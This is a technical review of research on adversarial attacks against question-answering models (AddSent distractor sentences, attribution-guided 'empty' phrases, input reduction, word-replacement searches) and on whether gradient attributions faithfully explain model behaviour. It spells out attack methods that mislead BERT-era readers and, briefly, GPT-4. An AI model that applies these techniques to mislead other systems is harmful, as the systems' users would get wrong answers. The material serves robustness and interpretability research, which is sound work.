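The work on the passage reader starts from an attack that Jia and Liang presented in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Their main method, AddSent, takes a passage and adds a final sentence that resembles an answer to the question but doesn't answer it.

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
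2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer. The program tries the remaining sentences on the reader and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

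Across sixteen published readers, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four readers that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop comes from ordinary mistakes, since AddSent counts the worst result across up to five versions of each question. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2. Jia and Liang call the readers' weakness overstability, meaning that the readers can't distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

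AddSent doesn't use gradients or any other information from inside the reader. Mudrakarta and colleagues wanted to know whether attributions could explain why some added sentences work and others don't.

### A rule from 100 examples, tested on 1,000

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested a reader by Yu and colleagues that had an F1 score of 84.6 on SQuAD, the best result at the time. They first looked at the attributions of the question words in 100 AddSent examples and noticed that an attack failed when the added sentence lacked a question word with a high attribution. In the question "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", "Australia" had a high attribution. The added sentence "According to net state product, Adelaide ranks 7 in New Zealand" didn't fool the reader, but a version that kept "Australia" did.

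Mudrakarta and colleagues then tested the pattern on 1,000 pairs of a question and an added sentence, using only questions the reader had originally answered correctly. Of these attacks, 508 succeeded and 492 failed. When a highly scored noun or adjective was missing from the added sentence, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. They don't give the group sizes, but 492 failures overall implies about 400 attacks in the first group and 600 in the second.

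| Added sentence | Attacks (approx.) | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks a highly scored noun or adjective | 400 | 252 (63%) | 148 (37%) |
| All others | 600 | 240 (40%) | 360 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 492 | 508 |

An attack is therefore about 1.6 times as likely to succeed if the added sentence keeps the highly scored words. The gap of 23 points is much too large to be chance, but keeping those words only weakly predicts whether a particular attack succeeds. A rule that predicts failure for every attack in the first row and success for every attack in the second is right 612 times out of 1,000, compared with 508 for predicting success every time. The rule wrongly predicts success for nearly half of the failed attacks.

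It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to the attributions. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, and a sentence that lacks a highly scored noun may also have lost several other question words. Mudrakarta and colleagues don't report how often attacks fail when the missing noun has a low score. If that figure were also near 63%, counting shared words would predict failed attacks just as well as computing gradients.

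Jia and Liang's analysis makes this a serious possibility. For a reader called BiDAF, they checked whether any four consecutive words of the question appeared verbatim in the original passage, which requires no access to the reader. This was true of 41.5% of the failed attacks and 21.0% of the successful ones. The corresponding figures for the attribution rule, calculated from the table above, are 51% and 29%. The two studies used different readers and the comparison is rough, but a simple text search separated failed from successful attacks about as well as the attributions did. Short questions were also more common among the failed attacks on BiDAF, 32.7% of which involved questions of at most eight words, compared with 11.8% of the successful ones.

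Mudrakarta and colleagues also show five failed attacks that succeeded after they rewrote the added sentence. In the clearest example, for the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" failed until they changed "Bracco" to "Melfi". The "Australia" rewrite is less clear, because it also changes "ranks" to "ranked" and moves the sentence to the front of the passage. Two other rewrites also move the sentence, and one of those doesn't restore any noun. Its only change in wording is from "2.5 billion years ago" to "1.5 billion years ago". The five examples illustrate how someone might use the rule, but without a count of the rewrites that failed, they add little to the test on 1,000 attacks.

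The 100 examples also suggested that attacks succeed because the reader is insensitive to changes in question words with low scores. In a question about who Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had a low score, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" caused the reader to answer incorrectly. But that sentence also replaced Kubiak with Crowton and changed the number, so the score of "Super" can explain only one of the three differences. The test on 1,000 attacks sorted them by missing words with high scores, so it tests only indirectly whether a low score means that the reader ignores a word.

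### Images and tables, with control phrases

The image system chooses among the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answers "very". Few of the words have high scores, and "symmetrical" isn't one of them. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced it with "spherical", the system still answered "very". It gave the same answer when they asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

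To measure this across the whole dataset, they ranked words by how often each was the top-scored word in a question, then kept only the highest-ranked words in every question. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its accuracy. But it keeps 44.3% of it with no words at all, so most of the remaining accuracy comes from the photographs and the system's answering tendencies. It is also sensible for the system to use "color", because the word indicates what type of answer is needed.

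The table system, Neural Programmer, answers by choosing a short series of operations and the table columns to apply them to. The attributions explain its choice of each operation. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the system chose the operation that selects the first row, and "gold" had a high score for that choice. The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of gold medals. This suggests testing the system on tables with their rows reordered. On an existing set of altered tables, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. The attributions also suggested that small words such as "at" were triggering operations, and deleting such words from the questions lowered accuracy to 28.5%.

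For both systems, Mudrakarta and colleagues used highly scored words to build phrases that add nothing to a question, such as "in not many words". As a control, they used equally empty phrases with low-scored words, such as "tell me" for the image system and "please answer" for the table system. In the combined figures below, a question counts as correct for one kind of phrase only if the system answers it correctly with every phrase of that kind.

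| System | Original accuracy | Phrases with highly scored words | Control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Table | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The phrases with highly scored words were mostly longer than the controls and, for the table system, more numerous, which gave them an unfair advantage. The gap remains in closer comparisons, however. The image system scores 32.5% with "in not many words" in front of the question and 49.8% with the equally long "answer this for me". For the table system, two of the attack phrases on their own lower accuracy to 5.6%, compared with 27.1% for the two control phrases.

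These controls are the best evidence in the study. They show that words with high scores had an unusually strong effect on these systems, and that a person could use the scores to find weaknesses that couldn't be seen from accuracy alone. But the phrases combine words that scored highly across many questions, so their success is weak evidence about whether the highlights on any one question are faithful.

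Words with low scores could still affect the answer. The control phrases lowered the image system's accuracy by 14 points. In another test, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually had low scores, such as "childhood" or "tweet". This changed the image system's answer to 24.4% of the questions it had originally got right.

A later experiment suggests that the phrases don't transfer well to other systems. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried them on two systems using VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. One had the same design as the 2018 image system, but Halbe trained it on VizWiz. Its accuracy was 48.8% on the original questions, 44.5% with "in not many words" in front and 45.9% with "answer this for me". The gap between these two phrases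 was 1.4 points, compared with 17 points earlier.

Halbe had computed the attributions on a third model, trained on other data, where "this" scored high. Halbe therefore used "Answer this for me", a control phrase in 2018, as one of the attacks. VizWiz also contains many unanswerable questions. Pythia, the second system, already labeled 58% of the original questions unanswerable, and Halbe's strongest phrase raised this to 97%. Such a system may give the same answer to any oddly worded question. Highlights from one model are thus a poor guide to another, even when the two are built alike.

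### How the baseline input changes the scores

All of these attributions depend on the choice of an empty question as the baseline. A toy reader shows how much the choice matters. Let $q$ be 1 if the question is present and $p$ be 1 if the deciding sentence of the passage is present, and let the output be

$$F(q, p) = p\,(0.6 + 0.4\,q)$$

The reader gives its answer a score of 0.6 from the passage alone, and the question adds 0.4. Integrated gradients for the full input, with $q = p = 1$, gives these results:

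| Baseline input | Score of question | Score of passage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty question, passage kept | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both empty | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Question kept, empty passage | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The reader and the input are the same in every row, and each sum is correct for its baseline. But if the software rescales colours to the largest score, the question is coloured at full strength in the first row, at quarter strength in the second and not at all in the third. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the first row's baseline. It suits a study of question words, but the picture doesn't show the 0.6 that the reader gets without any question.

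Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. They add that the baseline should also carry no signal of its own. An empty question paired with an intact photograph often doesn't produce a near-zero output, because the system may already favour an answer.

Researchers also disagree about which vectors should represent missing words. Mudrakarta and colleagues used the padding vector. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that this vector is untrained and could lie close to a real word by chance. It recommends BERT's mask vector, which is trained to stand in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares the two on the near-zero criterion. With inputs of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 with a mask baseline and 1.12 with a padding baseline.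 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a model trained with masks, but notes that language models that generate text one token at a time have no trained equivalent.

A near-zero output doesn't prove that the resulting scores are right. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted invented tokens into some training texts and let the token determine the label. Text classifiers trained on this data labelled almost all new texts with such tokens correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data did no better than chance. The planted token therefore had to be the most important word. The table gives the share of texts in which each method ranked it first when explaining the label probability from a BERT classifier.

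| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 48% | 80% | 27–28% |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 81% | 21% | 16% |
| Vanilla gradient | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Each of the three baselines was the best on one dataset, so these figures do not support a general recommendation. Explaining the raw score instead of the probability raised the mask baseline's results to 71%, 99% and 69%, still no better than the vanilla gradient. That result supports NeuralQA's choice of method more strongly than the tests on photographs do, though finding one decisive token is much easier than explaining a reader that combines a question with a passage. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once.

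The older systems may have been easier to explain. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test on a recurrent network, the kind that processes the question in the 2018 image system. With padding as the baseline, integrated gradients ranked the planted token first in 95% of the short reviews and 83% of the long ones. When the label depended on two tokens together, integrated gradients placed 67% to 78% of them in the top two positions, compared with 50% to 52% for the vanilla gradient. A method that works on one kind of network can fail on another, so the success of the 2018 attacks only weakly supports using the same procedure on a BERT reader.

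De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, applied integrated gradients to a BERT reader trained on SQuAD. In their example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage gave the practice sites and hotels of both teams. They saw no pattern in the scores and suspected that the zero baseline was the cause. They may be right, but they didn't try another baseline on the example, and the scores could also be accurate if the reader uses many words a little.

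De Cao and colleagues proposed a different method, DiffMask, which trains a small network to hide as many words as possible while keeping the reader's output nearly the same. It learns the vector that replaces a hidden word, so the user doesn't have to choose one. On the Broncos example it kept the question, "practice" in both sentences and the names of all the possible answers. This looks more sensible, but the comparison is again by eye. They did measure their own method, and found that the reader kept its original answer in over 90% of cases when DiffMask hid more than 95% of the tokens.

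### The same weaknesses in newer readers

Models newer than the 2017 and 2018 readers were also vulnerable to added text. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) trained BERT readers to withstand small, gradient-based changes to their input vectors, then tested them on Jia and Liang's sentences. The training improved their scores on ordinary questions but gave little extra protection against the added sentences. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested large language models on questions that require combining several facts, and included whole paragraphs of plausible but irrelevant text. All the models did worse, and GPT-4 lost 14 points of F1 with four such paragraphs. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the loss may be different for current ones.

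In *Applying Multilingual Models to Question Answering (QA)*, a university course project, San Joaquin and Skubacz (2022) applied Mudrakarta and colleagues' procedure to a BERT classifier that decides whether a passage answers a question. They computed integrated gradients for only five examples of each class. Full stops and commas often had high scores when the classifier judged a question answerable, as did question marks and dashes when it judged a question unanswerable. After San Joaquin and Skubacz replaced every full stop with a question mark and every comma with a dash, the classifier became less confident on many examples it had previously got right, and some of its answers became wrong.

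They took the result as evidence that integrated gradients can guide such attacks. But they didn't run a control like the one in the 2018 study, which used phrases with low-scored words. A passage in which every sentence ends with a question mark is strange, and a classifier might lose confidence in it whatever the attributions were. Replacing equally common characters that had low scores would have separated these explanations. DiffMask provides some independent support for the idea that punctuation matters, since it also kept punctuation through most layers of the SQuAD reader. De Cao and colleagues suggest a harmless reason, which is that punctuation shows where sentences end and so helps the reader model find the limits of an answer.

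## Input reduction: deleting the words that a gradient calls unimportant

If a question word has a low attribution, removing it should not change the reader's answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested this only indirectly, but Feng and colleagues tested it by repeatedly removing the lowest-scored word from a question and rescoring the remaining words, for as long as the reader gave the same answer. This process, which they call input reduction, often left one or two words that made no sense as a question, rather than the important words they expected.

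### The procedure

For SQuAD, Feng and colleagues used the DrQA Document Reader, an extractive reader from 2017 built on a recurrent network. The reader chooses the span with the highest product of start and end probabilities. Input reduction removes words from the question but not from the passage.

1. Run the reader on the full question and record its answer span.
2. Score every question word by gradient times input, using the gradient of the reader's confidence in that span.
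3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the reader on the shortened question. If it returns exactly the same span, go back to step 2. Otherwise put the word back and stop.

The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it works on wrong answers too. It removes words with negative scores first, which should itself raise the model's confidence somewhat along the way.

Deleting only the lowest-scored word can end the process early, because the answer may change when that word goes but survive the loss of the next-lowest. To find the shortest possible questions, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once and considers deleting any of the $k$ lowest-scored words. For a question that currently has $L$ words, they set

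$$k = \max(1, \min(5, L-3))$$

The search considers five words for deletion while the question has eight or more, three when it has six, and only the lowest-scored word when it has four or fewer.

### From a question to "did"

One SQuAD passage describes how John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla \$100,000 to develop a lighting system, which Tesla spent on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the reader correctly answers "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cuts the question to the single word "did". The reader gives the same answer, and its confidence rises to 0.91.

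A second example shows the deletions in order. In the passage, the Panthers "used the San Jose State practice facility" and the Broncos "practiced at Stanford University". The reader answers "Stanford University" at every step. The last column gives the product of the start and end probabilities, which the reader uses to choose its span.

| Question | Next word deleted | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
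| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
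| did practice Super? | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

"Broncos" has the lowest score in the full question, so it is deleted first. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question is about, yet the reader's confidence barely changes until the last row. There, deleting "Where" lowers the product from 0.84 to 0.20, five deletions after the question became unanswerable. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' statement that confidence stays high throughout.

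The wording of the passage may explain why the reader can answer without the team's name. Only the sentence about the Broncos uses "practiced" as a verb followed by a place, so a reader that matches "Where did ... practice" to that sentence would answer "Stanford University" for either team. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the question would test this, but Feng and colleagues don't report trying it.

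### How people answered the reduced questions

With beam search, reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words. To test whether such questions still made sense to people, Feng and colleagues took 200 questions that the reader had answered correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowdworkers and the reduced versions to another. The crowdworkers' F1 score was 80.58 on the originals and 31.72 on the reduced questions. They could still answer some reduced questions, presumably because a passage offers only a few likely answers and a remaining "Where" or "Who" narrows them down. The reader's accuracy is the same on both sets by construction.

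In a second test, crowdworkers saw the original question with two shortened versions of equal length, one produced by input reduction and the other by random deletion. They preferred the input-reduction version in 53.70% of cases. If each of the 200 questions received one vote, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no preference.

The contrast is less stark on the other tasks. For a system that answers questions about photographs, people preferred the version from input reduction 61.60% of the time, well over half. Feng and colleagues also tested a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" category). On neutral pairs, people's accuracy fell only from 55.40% to 52.66%. Some of the reduced sentences also still make sense. For example, one premise describes a man adjusting dials,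 and the model labels "a man is sleeping" a contradiction. Input reduction leaves only "sleeping", and a person could defend the same label from that word.

Feng and colleagues showed the randomly shortened questions to people, but they don't report how the reader model answered them. Those answers would show how much the gradient scores contribute. If the model also kept its answer on most random two-word questions, the Tesla result would show that it needs very little of the question, but not that the scores had identified the words it could do without.

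### Confident answers to malformed questions

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations for these results. One is that neural networks are overconfident, especially on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Image researchers call the extreme cases "rubbish examples", which are inputs that a person would not assign to any class but that a network classifies confidently. A question like "did" fits this description. Ordinary training rewards the reader for giving a high probability to the correct span for a well-formed question, but never for being uncertain about a malformed one.

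The softmax function makes this worse, because its probabilities add up to 1 even when no answer has much support. With only two candidate answers, whose scores are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability of the first is

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

Suppose the model gives two candidate answers scores of 6 and 4 on the full question, so the first has a probability of 0.88. If deleting most of the question lowers the scores to 2.5 and 0, the probability of the first answer rises to 0.92 even though its score has fallen, because the gap between the two scores has grown. The increase from 0.78 to 0.91 in the Tesla example could have happened this way.

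Overfitting is one possible cause of the excess confidence. Late in training, a network can keep lowering its training loss by making its predictions more extreme, without becoming more accurate. Feng and colleagues tested this by running input reduction on copies of the SQuAD reader saved after every pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not have solved the problem.

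The effect does not seem limited to one network. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced examples from the sentence-pair task, 50 for each of the three labels, to a model with a different design. It predicted the same label as the first model 81.3% of the time. Both models had probably learned similar associations between single words and labels. The SQuAD reader may have learned comparable associations, but Feng and colleagues report no such test for it.

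### Highlights that shift after a deletion

The other explanation is what Feng and colleagues call second-order sensitivity. A gradient measures first-order sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Second-order sensitivity is how much the word scores themselves change. Deleting a low-scored word may leave the answer the same but still rearrange the scores of all the other words.

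Their example is the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The first deletion removes "contest", and "advertisement" then has the highest score of the remaining words. The second removes "QuickBooks", and "advertisement" then has the lowest score, so it is deleted next.

These highlights come from leave-one-out, not the gradient, so the example doesn't directly show that gradient highlights would have shifted the same way. Feng and colleagues also don't report how far the scores moved or how often such reversals happen across the dataset.

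The leave-one-out formula does show how a reversal can happen. Deleting word $j$ changes the score of word $i$ by

$$\big[F(x_{-j}) - F(x_{-i,-j})\big] - \big[F(x) - F(x_{-i})\big]$$

where $x_{-i,-j}$ is the input without either word. If $j$ has a score of zero, then $F(x_{-j}) = F(x)$, and the change comes down to $F(x_{-i}) - F(x_{-i,-j})$. This is the effect of deleting $j$ when $i$ is already gone. The original score of $j$ measures only the effect of deleting it while $i$ is present, so a low score puts no limit on the change.

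The toy reader that finds the same fact in both word 1 and word 2 has this property. Suppose its answer stays the same as long as the output is above 0.5, and we score the words by leave-one-out.

| Words present | Scores | Output | Next deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1.1 | Word 1 (tied with word 2) |
| 2, 3 | 1.0, 0.1 | 1.1 | Word 3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | None, since the answer would change |

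Word 2 starts with a score of zero but is the only word left at the end, while word 3, the only word highlighted originally, has been deleted. Yet every score correctly predicts the effect of deleting its word, and it is reasonable for a reader to be able to find a fact in either of two places. The remaining words can therefore differ from the original highlights even when the scores are correct and the model is sensible.

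### What a nonsensical remainder shows

The Broncos example suggests that the highlights on the original question were not necessarily wrong, even though the question was reduced to "did". The low score for "Broncos" correctly implied that deleting the word would hardly affect the reader's confidence. The start probability went from 0.90 to 0.92 and the end probability from 0.89 to 0.88.

Feng and colleagues also attribute this failure to the model, and write that leave-one-out highlights could expose it by leaving "Broncos" uncoloured. Someone inspecting this question by eye who noticed the missing colour would have had good reason to be suspicious. Feng and colleagues add that the highlights on the full question can't reveal a fault that appears only after several deletions.

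But a reader that can do without a word may still have used it when it was there. De Cao and colleagues call the mistake of assuming the word was ignored hindsight bias. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of digits contained more 8s than 1s, which it did with over 99% accuracy. When they searched for the smallest input that preserved the network's decision, they were left with a single 8. The network must have counted both digits to be right so often, but the remaining 8 doesn't show this.

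They also ran an exhaustive version of the search on the Broncos question, using a BERT reader and allowing deletions from the passage as well. Only the answer, "Stanford University", was left. A reader that sees only those two words has little else to choose, so this result shows almost nothing about how it handles the full text. Feng and colleagues kept the passage, which makes their test more informative, but it too may not show how the reader handles the full input. The reader may use "Tesla", "spend" and "money" when they are present and fall back on another cue when they are not.

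The strange behaviour might also arise only because the questions are strange. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) object that it's unclear how a model should respond to unnatural text, a doubt that also applies to deletion tests of faithfulness. Instead of deleting words, they replaced them with others of the same type, so that the new question would usually be well formed but have a different answer or none. They looked for replacements that made the reader more confident in its old answer.

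Their reader was a large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2, so its training had included unanswerable questions. When they asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after the Spanish attack, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they asked the same question about Robert Oppenheimer, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

Welbl and colleagues first ran a small search, with one replacement per question and 32 randomly chosen substitutes. Replacing names succeeded on 34% of the questions, and replacing other words succeeded on over 60%. Larger searches raised these rates to more than half for names and 95% for other words. They then inspected 100 successful replacements of each type and judged 84% of the name replacements to be valid, but only 51% of the others. The invalid questions were ungrammatical or incoherent, or still had the same correct answer.

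A pretrained reader made similar mistakes on questions that people could understand, so unnatural wording can't be the whole explanation. But because these mistakes came from a search for failures, they show that many questions have at least one replacement that the reader handles badly, not that it handles typical replacements badly. The search also used no gradients, so its results are evidence about the reader but not about its highlights.

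### Training the reader to be less certain

If overconfidence is the problem, training might reduce it. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the training questions, collected the shortest versions, and trained the reader further to be uncertain about them. They measured uncertainty by entropy, written $H$, which is highest when a model gives all possible answers equal probability. The training maximises

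$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ for input $x$, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term preserves the reader's performance on ordinary questions. The program alternates between two batches of ordinary questions and two of reduced ones.

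| Measure on SQuAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's accuracy on ordinary questions | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| Average length of reduced questions | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| People's F1 on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| Preference over random deletion | 53.70% | 62.75% |

After this training, the Tesla question shrinks to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and the reader's confidence in its answer is 0.52. "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" previously shrank to "Where", and now shrinks only to "Where was Manned Center located". The reduced inputs lengthened less for the other tasks, from 1.50 to 2.20 words for sentence pairs and from 2.30 to 2.87 for questions about photographs.

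Feng and colleagues also trained the reader on questions shortened at random to the same lengths. This improved neither its accuracy nor the length of its reduced questions, so the benefit must depend on which words input reduction leaves, not just on seeing short questions. The result also indirectly suggests that the reader responds differently to random fragments than to the questions input reduction produces.

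Accuracy rose slightly, so the reader didn't need its confidence in fragments to answer ordinary questions. Input reduction can cut a question to "did" for one reader and leave most of it for another, even when the two are about equally accurate on SQuAD. What remains thus depends heavily on how a reader treats fragments, which ordinary test questions don't measure.

The longer remainders are weaker evidence that the reader now pays closer attention to full questions, because the training penalised confidence on heavily shortened questions and the evaluation then measured how far a question could be shortened. Feng and colleagues describe the trained models as more interpretable, but they don't report whether the highlights became more faithful or whether "Broncos" received a higher score. They also don't report testing the new reader on questions with replaced words, a test Welbl and colleagues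 later ran on their own reader. "Tesla" is still missing from the longer remainder of the Tesla question.

### Later tests on pretrained models

Of the later tests, only *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) ran input reduction on a pretrained SQuAD reader. Only 0.1% to 0.4% of the BERT reader's reduced questions consisted entirely of stop words, which are very common words such as "did" and "the". Without the questions' average length or a test with people, we can't tell whether BERT's reduced questions made more sense overall.

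Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested classifiers in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. They scored words by gradient times input and deleted the lower-scoring half in a single step. Crowdworkers judged 86% of the resulting texts to be meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals. Yet models based on RoBERTa gave the same label as before in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas random guessing would have matched in 33% to 50%. Again, the study did not compare this with deleting a random half, so the result shows that the classifiers tolerate damaged text, but not how well gradient scores identify unimportant words.

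Gupta and colleagues also tested standard calibration methods, which are meant to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. The methods worked on ordinary inputs but made almost no difference to how often the classifiers gave damaged inputs their original labels. One of them, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by the same number, so the top label stays the same. Training with an entropy term worked much better. It reduced agreement with the original label to an average of 35% across all their ways of damaging a text, though accuracy on undamaged text fell by more than a percentage point in some cases. Feng and colleagues had seen no such loss on SQuAD.

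A brief search found no repetition of input reduction on language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work shortens prompts in other ways. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) deletes parts of few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of a task, and checks whether the content of the model's output stays the same. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and more for larger models (85.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 51.7% for Llama-3.1-8B). *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) shortens questions by keeping only certain parts of speech. Neither method chooses words by attribution, so neither tests whether these models can do without the words that have low gradient scores.

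## Comparing highlights with the words a careful reader would need

Someone who looks at highlights before deciding which words should matter can explain almost any pattern, as Fast Forward Labs did with "subordinate" and "dominant". A stricter approach is to decide in advance which words a correct reading requires, then measure how much attribution they get. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) did this in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* for two kinds of question, and checked the results by changing the questions and passages.

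On one definition, a model has human-level competence at a task if it gives correct answers, relies mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant, and keeps doing so when the text changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. Highlights are evidence about only the second of these conditions.

### Which words should matter

The first kind of question involves coreference, which means that two expressions refer to the same person or thing. Given "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii", a reader asked who was born in Hawaii has to connect "He" with "Barack Obama". The second kind involves comparison, such as "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" Ray Choudhury and colleagues expect a careful reader to take three steps:

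1. Interpret the question. "Came out" asks for release dates, and "earlier" asks for the lower one.
2. Find the matching expressions in the passage, in this case the two titles with their dates, 2003 and 1932.
3. Carry out the operation, by comparing the dates or by working out who "He" is.

They tested only the third step because it depends on the other two. For each question, they made one group of words that should matter and another of words that should not.

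| Question type | Should matter | Should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Question words that express the comparison, such as "earlier" | Other question words, except verbs and the things being compared |
| Coreference | Passage words that refer to the relevant person or thing | Other passage words, except those that also appear in the question |

For the film question, the test therefore compares "earlier" only with words such as "which" and "or". It leaves out the two dates, so a reader model that never used them could still pass this part of the test.

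Ray Choudhury and colleagues scored the words in two ways. Occlusion, which is much like leave-one-out, replaces one word with BERT's mask token and measures the change in the reader's score. Integrated gradients, which they used with a mask baseline, produces a list of numbers for each word. They tried three ways of reducing this list to a single score, and checked them by dividing the words at random into two groups, whose scores should rarely differ significantly. Only the norm, a measure of the overall size of the numbers, behaved as expected, so they used it. But a norm has no sign, so "earlier" can score highly even if it counts against the reader's answer, and the word scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

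A question passed if a t-test found that the words that should matter had a significantly higher average score than the others.

### Five readers on changed questions

The five readers were RoBERTa-large and four sizes of BERT, all based on models from 2018 and 2019. Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 23,000 comparison questions and 20,000 coreference questions.

The counterfactuals for the comparison questions replace the comparison word with its opposite. In one question, changing "earlier" to "later" changes the answer from The Mask Of Fu Manchu to Blind Shaft. The counterfactuals for coreference are 100 passages changed by hand, each with a new sentence that gives the question a different answer. In one example, the question asks for the last name of a person who had an aunt at Auschwitz, and the answer changes from Górecki to Wazowski. The old answer stays in the passage,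 so a reader can't get both versions right by picking the most frequent name.

They also replaced comparison words with opposites that never appeared in the training questions. A person who understands "younger" also understands "more junior", and the test checks whether a reader model can too. The table gives F1 scores.

| Reader | Coreference, original | Coreference, changed | Comparison, original | Comparison, changed | Comparison, unseen words |
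|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 74.0 | 35.8 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 67.2 | 29.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

A reader that ignores the comparison word gives the same answer to both versions of a question, so it gets exactly one right, and its two scores add up to about 100. RoBERTa's scores add up to 198.3, so it must be using the word. BERT-small's add up to 113.5, not much more than if it ignored the word.

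Even the readers that use the word don't seem to have learned comparison in general. With unseen words, RoBERTa's score falls by more than 20 points and BERT-base's falls to 58.1, not far above the 50 expected from guessing between two films. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the readers learned particular words. A highlight on "earlier" could therefore be faithful and still mislead a person about what the reader can do.

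The BERT readers lost between 35 and 43 points on coreference, and RoBERTa lost 21. Ray Choudhury and colleagues take this to mean that the readers don't follow the expected steps. That seems fair for the BERT readers but a little harsh for RoBERTa, which still handled most of the changed passages. Some of the loss may come from distraction, since Jia and Liang showed that an added sentence can mislead a reader even without coreference.

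It's unclear what the readers do instead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried several simple rules that pick the sentence most similar to the question and then a name of the expected type. The best rule scored 21.5 F1 on the full set of coreference questions, compared with 50.9 for BERT-small, so even the weakest reader does more than follow such a rule.

### Two attribution methods with opposite results

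Ray Choudhury and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in an alignment score. A question counts towards the score if the reader answers both versions exactly right and the words that should matter have significantly higher attributions.

| Reader | Coreference, integrated gradients | Coreference, occlusion | Comparison, integrated gradients | Comparison, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
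| RoBERTa-large | 33.3% | 69.7% | 33.8% | 67.0% |
| BERT-large | 12.5% | 58.3% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| BERT-base | 21.4% | 42.9% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
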